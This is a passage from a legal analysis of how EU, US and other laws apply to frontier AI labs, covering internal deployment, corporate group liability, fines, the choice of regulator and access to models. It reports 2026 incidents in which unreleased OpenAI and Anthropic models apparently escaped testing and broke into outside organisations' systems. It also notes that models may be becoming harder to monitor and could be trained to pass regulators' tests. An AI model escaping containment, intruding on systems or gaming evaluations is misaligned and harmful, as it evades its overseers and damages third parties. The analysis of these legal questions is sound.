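The first route has the strongest basis because the definition explicitly mentions own use. The second is harder to accept because placing something on a market usually means supplying it to somebody else. All four routes also require a connection with the EU. DeepMind's researchers in London are outside the EU, so their use of an unreleased model would not be enough to establish one. A lab could try to avoid the first three routes by keeping its unreleased systems away from staff in the EU, but the fourth might still apply if those staff received the results.

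Another objection is that all four routes concern systems, whereas the duties on systemic risk concern models. Pistillo answers with Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Labs generally have to build a model into a system before staff can do much with it, so this would cover most internal use. But EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to add duties to them.

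Recital 97 also exempts a lab from the model duties when the lab uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines give the reverse case as their example of internal use, where the processes are essential to such a product or service or do affect people's rights. A model that helps staff schedule meetings would probably fall outside the Act. The case for calling a model "essential" is much stronger if it writes much of the code for a lab's public chatbot, though nobody has yet tested the word in court.

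Two provisions could still exempt internal models from the Act. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a lab develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly, mainly because of the word "sole". A model built to study how neural networks represent information could qualify for the exemption, but a model that helps to develop the lab's next product could not. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, where the term means work under controlled conditions at laboratory scale. The summary concedes that the Commission could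 choose a broader meaning that includes research on the scale of the CERN particle accelerator. Frontier labs would argue for the broader meaning, since much of their work is both scientific and commercial.

Pistillo proposes that the Article 2(8) exemption covers a model during training and testing, and ends when the lab deploys it to customers or to its own staff. This fits the article's wording, which refers to putting a model into service as well as placing it on the market. However, the exemption would then depend on when testing turns into use, which may be hard to determine if a lab's engineers are working with a model while other staff are still testing it.

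The EU AI Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that such testing is often hard to distinguish from laboratory development. Publication can also end a researcher's protection. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics may be liable under the Act when they post their models or code online alongside a paper. The Act might therefore cover a university group that publishes a modest model but not a lab that keeps a far more capable one to itself.

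### The summer 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. MLex (2026) reported that another incident, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website, came to light around the start of September.

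The Commission has given two different reasons why the AI Act might apply. In September it told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the labs' testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October an unnamed official gave a narrower reason in Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts that article, the official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The OpenAI incident had affected Hugging Face customers in the EU.

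Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and he called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, took the opposite view. He told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

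Scannell has the stronger argument about escape. To place a model on the market, a provider has to supply it in the course of business, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face when its models broke in. The rule on real-world testing does not help the Commission much either. It removes an exemption for tests that a developer chooses to run outside the laboratory, and an accident is hard to describe as such a test. Even if the exemption did not apply, the Commission would still need one of the triggers in Article 2(1). International law would probably let the EU regulate foreign conduct with substantial effects on its territory, but legislators did not base the test for models on such effects.

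The September explanation is more promising for the Commission, because its guidelines already treat some internal use as placing on the market. The Commission would have to show that the tests were essential to a product or service for others, or that they affected the rights of people in the EU. The first argument is weaker, because if tests counted as essential to whatever product a lab later sells, almost all testing would be placing on the market and Article 2(8) would exempt very little. The second is stronger, at least if the intrusions exposed the personal data of people in the EU.

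On Pistillo's reading, a model that OpenAI or Anthropic had only tested would still be exempt, but one that their staff were already using for ordinary work might not be. To decide whether a model was exempt, the Commission would therefore also need to know what else the lab was doing with it at the time.

In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both labs, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the plans said the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it had sent both labs requests for information and was assessing their replies.

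A case about risk assessment could avoid some of these difficulties. Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. If OpenAI or Anthropic later released one of the models in the EU, the Commission could argue that the lab's duties extended back to the tests. The lab would reply that Article 2(8) still exempts what happened before release. The Commission's argument would be much weaker if the lab never released the model. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, so the Commission can say they existed in July 2026, even though it gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August.

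Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption. He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption covers models that break out of tests and enter the market on their own.

The dispute about internal use hardly arises under California's law. If a model's training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, a large developer had to manage the catastrophic risks of using it internally, whether or not it ever reached a customer. It is less clear whether the lab broke a duty. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. They must also report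 a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company could easily meet none of these criteria. The attorney general might have a better case if the lab had failed to follow its own published safety framework.

New York's law was not yet in force, but if it had been, its territorial reach might have been wider than expected. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City, and a model that enters a New York company's systems is arguably "operating" partly in the state, even if its developer never meant it to leave California. China's generative AI rules would not apply to either lab's tests, because neither lab was offering the models to the Chinese public. The UK has no frontier AI statute, but its general laws on data protection and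 computer misuse could matter if an incident affected people or computers there.

Ordinary hacking laws avoid much of this difficulty because they depend on unauthorised access to a computer, whether or not the intruding model was on sale. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. But hacking laws were written for human intruders, and many require the defendant to have acted knowingly. A court may therefore have to decide whether a company can knowingly commit a break-in that its model carried out without instructions.

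## Choosing which company in the group to hold responsible

Once a regulator knows its law covers a lab, it has to address its order or fine to a particular company. If DeepMind Technologies in London trains a model, Google LLC in California releases it and Google Ireland sells it to Europeans, the regulator might have reason to pursue any of the three. Its choice can affect the size of the fine and, in EU data-protection cases, which country's authority is in charge.

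American law usually holds each company responsible only for its own conduct. EU competition law takes the group as a whole as its starting point, and EU lawmakers and judges have applied part of that approach to data protection. It is still unclear how much of it applies to AI.

### Separate companies in American and Canadian law

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), which concerned a chemical plant in Michigan. The US government sued CPC International, which later renamed itself Bestfoods, for the cost of cleaning up waste from the plant. CPC was the parent of the plant's defunct owner, Ott Chemical Company. The federal clean-up law applies to anyone who "owned or operated" a facility when the pollution happened, and the government argued that this included the parent.

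The justices unanimously held that a parent company does not operate a plant merely because it controls the subsidiary that does. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, from the law firm that argued CPC's side, notes that they began from the "deeply ingrained" principle that a parent is not liable for its subsidiaries' acts. The principle exists to protect investors, but it also lets a group put its most dangerous work in a company with few assets.

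The government could still make the parent pay in two situations. A court can ignore the separation between the companies, known as "piercing the corporate veil", but American courts generally do this only when the owner has abused that separation, for example to commit fraud. The parent is also liable if it ran the plant itself. According to Venable (1998), a US law firm, the parent or its agent must have managed, directed or conducted activities related to the pollution. Approving the subsidiary's budget or choosing its directors is not enough.

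Many executives hold jobs at both parent and subsidiary, and American courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when they do its business. The justices were more interested in a CPC manager who had no position at Ott but had played a large part in dealing with the plant's environmental problems, and they sent the case back to the lower courts to examine that manager's role. Similar evidence against a lab's parent might be an email in which one of the parent company's executives overruled the subsidiary's safety staff and ordered a release.

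The *Bestfoods* principle rarely limits an American regulator today, because the company that develops and releases the models is usually American and has plenty of money. At Anthropic, that company is also the parent. The principle would matter more if a lab moved its riskiest research into a thinly funded subsidiary. California's SB 53 would partly address that because its revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, but it does not make those affiliates liable for the penalty.

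Canadian courts also consider each company separately, as an Ontario judge did with OpenAI in November 2025. Canadian news publishers had sued ten OpenAI companies, alleging that they copied articles to train models. Cottier and McCann report in *Ontario Court Confirms Jurisdiction in OpenAI Copyright Dispute* that the judge let the case continue against six of them, including OpenAI Inc. and OpenAI OpCo LLC. The other four were OpenAI GP LLC and three companies connected with OpenAI's start-up investment fund. Wolanski and Taillieu report in *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use* that the judge released these four from the case because nobody had established that they took part in the alleged copying.

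For each company, the publishers had to show an arguable link to Ontario, such as doing business, committing a wrong or making a relevant contract there. Lenczner Slaght, which represents the publishers, describes evidence in *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025) that OpenAI companies collected data from Canadian websites with automated crawlers, advertised to people in Ontario and signed contracts with customers there. The judge also accepted, for this early stage, that some companies had profited from wrongs their subsidiaries committed in Ontario. This kind of argument can keep a parent company in a case even if it never dealt with Canadians itself.

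OpenAI has appealed, and Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer, thinks the judge overlooked important precedents. Canada's Supreme Court has held that carrying on business in a province requires a physical presence, but OpenAI's activities in Ontario were all online. One link to Ontario is enough in principle, so the ruling could survive on the alleged copying or the contracts, though Sookman also criticizes the reasoning on those. The judge did not decide whether Canadian copyright law covers training in another country. The appeal should interest any government that is only a market state for a lab, because its courts may have only online activity to rely on.

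### The single economic unit in EU law

EU competition rules apply to "undertakings", which are economic units that can consist of several companies if one controls the others. This definition is meant to stop a group that makes its decisions centrally from limiting its liability by choosing which company carries them out.

In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice explained when a parent company is liable for its subsidiary's conduct. The Commission had fined Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, because its subsidiaries joined a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. The judges held that if a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the Commission may presume that the parent controls how the subsidiary behaves on the market. The Commission doesn't have to show that the parent knew about the cartel. The parent can rebut the presumption by proving that the subsidiary made its own commercial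 decisions, but parents rarely manage this. If the parent owns a much smaller share, the Commission has to prove that the parent actually exercised control.

A subsidiary can also be liable for its parent's infringement. Daimler, the German manufacturer, had taken part in a price-fixing cartel, and Sumal, a Spanish company, had bought two trucks from Daimler's Spanish subsidiary. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that Sumal could claim damages from the subsidiary if the subsidiary and Daimler formed one economic unit and the subsidiary's business had a concrete link to the infringement. Selling the same trucks could supply that link, but a Daimler subsidiary in an unrelated business would not have been liable.

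Holding a subsidiary liable for its parent's breach would be very useful against frontier labs, because the parent is usually in California and the subsidiary in Dublin. Anthropic's Irish company sells access to the models that its parent develops, so the link between them is at least as close as the one between the truck companies in *Sumal*. But that case was a claim for damages under competition law, and no court has yet held a local subsidiary liable for its parent's breach of the AI Act.

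The Commission already uses the doctrine against a company that owns a frontier lab. *Diritto e nuove tecnologie. Rubrica di aggiornamento dell'OGID* (2026) records that in July 2026 the Court of Justice upheld a €4.1 billion fine over Google's conduct with its Android phone software, in a case that Google and Alphabet brought together. Alphabet became Google's parent only in 2015, part-way through the infringement, so the EU's lower court had made it jointly liable for only about €1.5 billion of the fine. Adding a new parent company therefore doesn't erase a subsidiary's earlier liability, but the new parent doesn't take on all of it.

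Data-protection authorities can use the doctrine too, but so far they have used it mainly to raise the maximum fine. Denmark prosecuted ILVA, a furniture chain in the Lars Larsen Group, for keeping old customer data too long. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, the prosecutor asked for 1.5 million Danish kroner, based on the group's turnover, but the first court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice which turnover counted.

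In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a group's worldwide turnover may set the maximum GDPR fine, as Pingen (2025) reports in *ECJ*. Ropes & Gray's *What the European Court of Justice's Ruling on Parental Liability for GDPR* adds that this applies even if the parent and the other companies in the group did nothing wrong. According to Newman (2025), in *GDPR fines must factor in a company's 'economic capacity'*, the fine must still be proportionate, and authorities must consider the "material economic capacity" of the company they fine. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* explains that judges must consider the whole undertaking when they assess that capacity, so a parent's wealth can count too.

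ILVA gives regulators less power than Akzo does. In Akzo the parent had to pay, whereas in ILVA the Danish court could fine only the subsidiary, though it could impose a larger fine. An authority that fined a lab's Irish subsidiary on the same basis would have to collect the money from that subsidiary.

### Finding the provider under the AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* reproduces, covers a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". To be the provider, a company must develop the model or have it developed, and must place it on the market under its own name or trademark, but it doesn't have to own the model.

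In a corporate group, company A might train a model that company B owns and company C sells to Europeans. If B commissioned the model from A and C sells it under B's brand, B is the provider. If C commissioned the model and sells it under its own brand, C is the provider, whoever owns the weights. A is a contractor in both cases and would become the provider only if it also put the model on the market under its own name.

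Under these rules, the provider of Google's Gemini models is probably Google LLC. DeepMind Technologies doesn't sell models to the public, and Google Ireland is unlikely to have commissioned Gemini, but only the group's internal contracts could confirm which company is the provider.

In some groups, there may be no single company that clearly meets both parts of the definition. A research subsidiary might develop a model on its own initiative while a sister company markets it under the parent's trademark. The Commission could argue that "other body" covers the whole group, but the phrase fits an unincorporated consortium better. The Commission might do better to argue that the marketing company had the model developed, since companies in a group rarely train expensive models without someone higher up agreeing to pay.

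The documents a provider must file or sign may help the Commission more than legal doctrine. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, and a foreign provider must give its EU representative a written mandate. A company that has named itself as the provider in both documents will struggle to deny it when the Commission imposes a fine. The Commission should still check whether that company can change the model, because a group may prefer to name one that has little to lose.

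### Whose turnover Article 101 counts

The provider's size matters because Article 101 of the Act ties the maximum fine to turnover. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, current to July 2026, the Commission may fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of "their annual total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year" or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum of 7% or €35 million that commentaries sometimes quote instead comes from Article 99 and is for banned practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation.

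Article 101 does not state whether a provider's turnover includes the rest of its group. If the provider is a subsidiary with a turnover of €200 million in a group with a turnover of €400 billion, the turnover could be either figure.

| Turnover counted | 3% of turnover | Fixed amount | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group, €400 billion | €12 billion | €15 million | €12 billion |
| Subsidiary alone, €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | €15 million |

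The maximum fine is 800 times higher if the whole group's turnover counts. If only the subsidiary's turnover counts, the maximum is €15 million, because the subsidiary's turnover is below €500 million and 3% of it is less than that amount. A group this large could treat that fine as a minor business expense.

As Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* shows, Article 99 sets its percentages for cases in which "the offender is an undertaking", the term that brings in the whole group under competition law. Article 101, in the same chapter, refers only to "providers" and "their" turnover. A lab could argue that legislators would have repeated "undertaking" if they had wanted to count the group, and courts tend to read penalties strictly. ILVA doesn't fully answer this argument, because the judges there relied on a recital in the data-protection law that expressly refers to competition law, and the AI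 Act has no such recital.

The Commission would reply that Article 101 also requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A €15 million maximum would hardly deter a group with €400 billion in turnover, and any lab could lower its maximum fine to that amount by making a small subsidiary the provider. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, also bases fines on a provider's turnover. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Commission was considering counting revenue from Elon Musk's other companies when it calculated a fine for X under that act.

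The Court of Justice would probably accept the Commission's reading, since the alternative makes the percentage so easy to avoid. But the difference in wording weakens the Commission's case, and the Court can cancel, reduce or increase any fine under Article 101. The Commission would be safest naming an operating company with a large turnover of its own whenever the facts allow it. If Google LLC is the provider of Gemini, for example, the maximum should be billions of euros on either reading.

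Naming the parent would not necessarily settle whose turnover counts. Many parents are holding companies that own shares and sell nothing, so they may have almost no turnover except in the group's consolidated accounts. The Commission would then need "turnover" to mean the group's turnover, even if it could prove that the parent was the provider.

Whichever turnover is used to calculate the maximum, the Commission can impose a lower fine. When deciding the amount, it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It also has to prove that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

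### What a representative adds

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. Providers of some open-source models are exempt, unless the models pose systemic risk.

The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and gives information to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can write to the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider about any question of compliance. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. That could give the AI Office an early warning about a lab that is hiding something, but only if the lab has told the representative enough to notice.

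A representative usually can't retrain the model or switch it off, and it holds very little of the lab's money. The AI Office can't make it pay the provider's fine, because Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines only on providers. Article 99 also allows fines on representatives who neglect their own duties, but only those who act for providers of high-risk AI systems. The AI Office could fine a lab for failing to appoint a representative, but it would then have to collect the money from a company with nobody in the EU to notify.

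The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, similarly requires many foreign companies that serve or monitor people in the EU to appoint a representative there (Article 27). One of the law's recitals suggests that authorities can take enforcement action against the representative for the company's breaches, but in 2021 the English High Court held that the representative is not liable for them. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the EU's data-protection authorities, is consistent with that ruling.

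Authorities penalise companies that neglect the duty to appoint an EU representative. In July 2026 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot Character.AI, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists violations including the late appointment of an EU representative, poor privacy information and weak age checks. The Garante addressed the fine to the American company itself.

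South Korea requires large foreign AI companies that have no office in the country to appoint a domestic agent. The agent submits safety reports and helps with other duties under the AI Basic Act. If the agent breaks the rules in doing this work, the law treats the foreign company as having broken them. The maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine alone would not persuade a lab that had decided to refuse, but a lab that wants Korean customers will probably appoint an agent anyway, because it is cheap and refusing would annoy the government.

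### How a lab can choose its data-protection authority

A company with an office in the EU may be able to deal with one national data-protection authority instead of several. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads cases that affect people in several member states. It has to consult the other authorities concerned, but it is the company's sole point of contact. Appointing a representative does not bring a company into this system, because a representative is not an establishment.

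Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish authority leads a large share of the biggest cases. A company might choose Ireland for its taxes or workforce, and may also hope that its regulator will be easier to deal with. The law limits this choice by making the lead regulator depend on where the company actually makes its decisions.

In January 2019, France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google LLC €50 million over its privacy information and its consent for personalised advertising. Google argued that Ireland's regulator should handle the case. The CNIL replied that Google's Dublin office had no power to decide how Google used the data it collected when people created an account on a new Android phone, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros*.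 Google LLC made those decisions in the United States, so Google had no lead authority and the CNIL could act alone.

The Dublin office did real business, including some advertising sales, but the CNIL gave this no weight. Data Protection Report's *First multi-million Euro GDPR fine* (2019) explains that the CNIL considered only who made decisions about the data in question, and noted that Google's own privacy policy did not describe Google Ireland as the company making them. Google had announced that it would give Dublin more decision-making power by January 2019, and Covington's *Google Fined EUR 50 Million in France for GDPR Violation* (2019) suggests that the CNIL used the months before then to act. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

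In February 2024 the European Data Protection Board adopted much the same test for the whole EU in its *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller*. Under the opinion, a European headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to put those decisions into effect. If the company makes those decisions outside the EU, every national authority can act separately. The company has to prove its claim, for example with internal records, and authorities may check it. The Board added that the GDPR does not permit "forum shopping", which means choosing a regulator simply by declaring where the main office is.

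The Board reasons that a lead authority needs to be close to the people who can answer its questions and carry out its orders. Staff at a Dublin sales office usually can't do either.

However, the opinion covers only companies with establishments in several EU countries. A lab with a single European office could therefore argue that the regulator in that country is its lead authority, even if the office makes few of the important decisions. OpenAI was in roughly that position in 2024.

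The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, recounted the events in its judgment on Italy's fine against OpenAI. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had no company in the EU. It formed its Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after a ChatGPT data breach, and on 30 March the Garante temporarily banned the service from using Italians' data. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February, two days after the Board adopted its opinion, the Irish authority told OpenAI that it recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's establishment.

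In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported a data breach and had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) is addressed to OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which it identifies as the American company that runs ChatGPT. The Garante had sent the Irish regulator its files on ongoing violations, but kept those on violations it considered to have ended before 15 February 2024.

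The Tribunale di Roma annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the Garante lost jurisdiction over the case when Ireland became the lead authority, because the European Data Protection Board had told authorities in a 2019 opinion to transfer pending cases when a company sets up its first EU establishment. This rule applies until an authority adopts its final decision, and the Garante had not adopted one by February 2024.

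The judge also rejected the distinction between finished and continuing violations. Under that distinction, an authority would have to examine the merits of a case to determine whether it had the power to do so, and one dispute could be split between two authorities. Other European authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, lists no appeal.

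The fine had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, warns that perhaps nobody can now punish OpenAI for what it did before it had an Irish establishment. Ireland's authority to lead comes from that establishment, and the judge did not explain how that authority could cover conduct that had ended earlier. The commentary gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened an EU office and had it recognized as an establishment a month before the first fine, all of those cases might collapse.

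The warning may be too pessimistic. The Board's 2019 opinion says that a transferred case continues before the new lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority could not act on past violations. But the opinion was mainly about continuing violations, and OpenAI could argue in Dublin that the new authority has no power over past ones. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this question.

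Until it does, an authority investigating a lab with no EU establishment would be wise to reach a final decision quickly. The Garante reached its decision more than eight months after Ireland's recognition of OpenAI. National authorities can still adopt urgent temporary measures and handle cases that substantially affect people only in their own country. Neither power would have saved the Italian fine, because it was a permanent penalty for conduct that affected users across Europe.

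A lab that moves to Dublin can still be fined. Euronews' *Irlanda, autorità per privacy sanziona Google per 403 milioni di euro* (2026) reports that the Irish authority fined Google €403 million in September 2026. That is more than 26 times what the Garante had demanded from OpenAI. The lab does gain the advantage of dealing with a single regulator, and it may avoid penalties for its older conduct.

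A lab can't choose its regulator under the AI Act by opening an office in a particular EU country. The Commission, through its AI Office, is the sole enforcer of the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, whether the provider has an office in Dublin, in Paris or nowhere in the EU. The lab can still influence which of its companies counts as the provider.

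## Getting documents, testimony and model access across borders

Once a regulator has chosen the responsible company, it needs evidence of what that company did. For a frontier model, this evidence consists mainly of test results, risk assessments, internal messages and the model itself. For most labs, the parent company in the United States controls nearly all of it. A foreign regulator can ask the lab for the evidence or demand it under a law that penalises refusal, and the European Union did both in 2026.

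### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, two ways to get information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 91 covers documents and answers to questions, and Article 92 covers access to the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 91* and Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describe roughly the following sequence.

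1. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it demands anything.
2. The Commission sends a written request. It can ask for the documents that the Act already obliges the provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
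3. The provider or its EU representative answers. Lawyers may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.
4. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.
5. The Commission adopts a decision that tells the provider what access to give and by when. Its own staff or outside experts then test the model.

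Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and other "technical means". The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the Commission can ask for the model weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity, which a lab could otherwise use to study their prompts and train its next model to pass the tests.

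Outside experts must be independent of the provider, and the Commission checks for contracts between the two over at least the previous twelve months. The experts must also protect the provider's trade secrets, and the provider can object to an expert who doesn't meet the criteria.

The Commission can use these powers without sending inspectors to San Francisco. It orders the lab to open a connection and can fine it for refusing. But the Commission depends on the lab's honesty, because neither article lets it search the lab's offices or question executives under oath. It may never learn that an important document exists.

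### The first requests, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, which acts as EU representative for model providers.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Those companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Only some developers of the "most advanced" models had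 to answer questions about safety, and Virkkunen would not name them. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

The safety questions covered how labs stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and computers that hold it. The Commission also asked how much access labs give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

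Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. It must answer a request the Commission makes by formal decision. The AI Office seems to be following a similar pattern. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, but Euractiv reports that a company that does not reply would first get another request and risk a fine only if it ignored that one too.

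In October, the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both labs had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the labs had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

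According to officials' remarks carried by Euronext, both labs told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. But Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by early December. The Commission had not yet demanded access to either lab's models under Article 92, judging by the spokesperson's statement that Stanciuc quotes. Neither these replies nor the answers to the August requests are public, so it is too early to tell whether Article 91 produces information that labs would not have volunteered. The October requests at least suggest that the AI Office will not accept whatever a lab chooses to send.

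The AI Office has few people to read the answers. In June it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web reported in late July that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people, though it may have counted a slightly different group. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

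Partly for this reason, the Commission would rather persuade than compel. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool, with formal powers to be used if these fail. That is sensible for a small team, but a lab that knows the team is small may be more willing to send an incomplete answer and wait for a follow-up.

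### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed the same two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, in a consumer-protection investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

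The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry, so it can question an AI lab without an AI law. If a lab tells customers that its safeguards work and its own tests show that they don't, those tests are evidence of deception. But the FTC has to connect its questions to a possible unfair or deceptive practice, while the AI Office can ask a lab how it assessed a catastrophic risk even if the lab has misled nobody.

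If a lab refuses, the FTC can ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and anyone who then disobeys the judge risks being held in contempt. The labs, their executives and most of their records are in the United States, so the FTC does not need another country's help and avoids the problem it had in the Saint-Gobain case, when it tried to mail a subpoena to a company in France. Questioning an executive under oath may also reveal documents the regulator didn't know to ask for, and is much more likely to do so than a written request to a lab's Dublin representative.

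### How the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5

The EU's best-known success in getting access to a model came mostly through negotiation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave a preview to a small group of mainly American organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026).

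The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the preview in April, by agreement with Anthropic. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer quotes, thought Anthropic might be giving access only to the best outside testers to reduce leaks and bureaucracy. Law said the British institute had a "proven track record", while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

European politicians began to press for access in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen asking for ENISA to get access to the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. On 11 May the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying it had met Anthropic four or five times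 but had not yet discussed access to its models. But Schaefer reports that the Commission had been trying to get Mythos for weeks, so it is unclear how directly it had asked.

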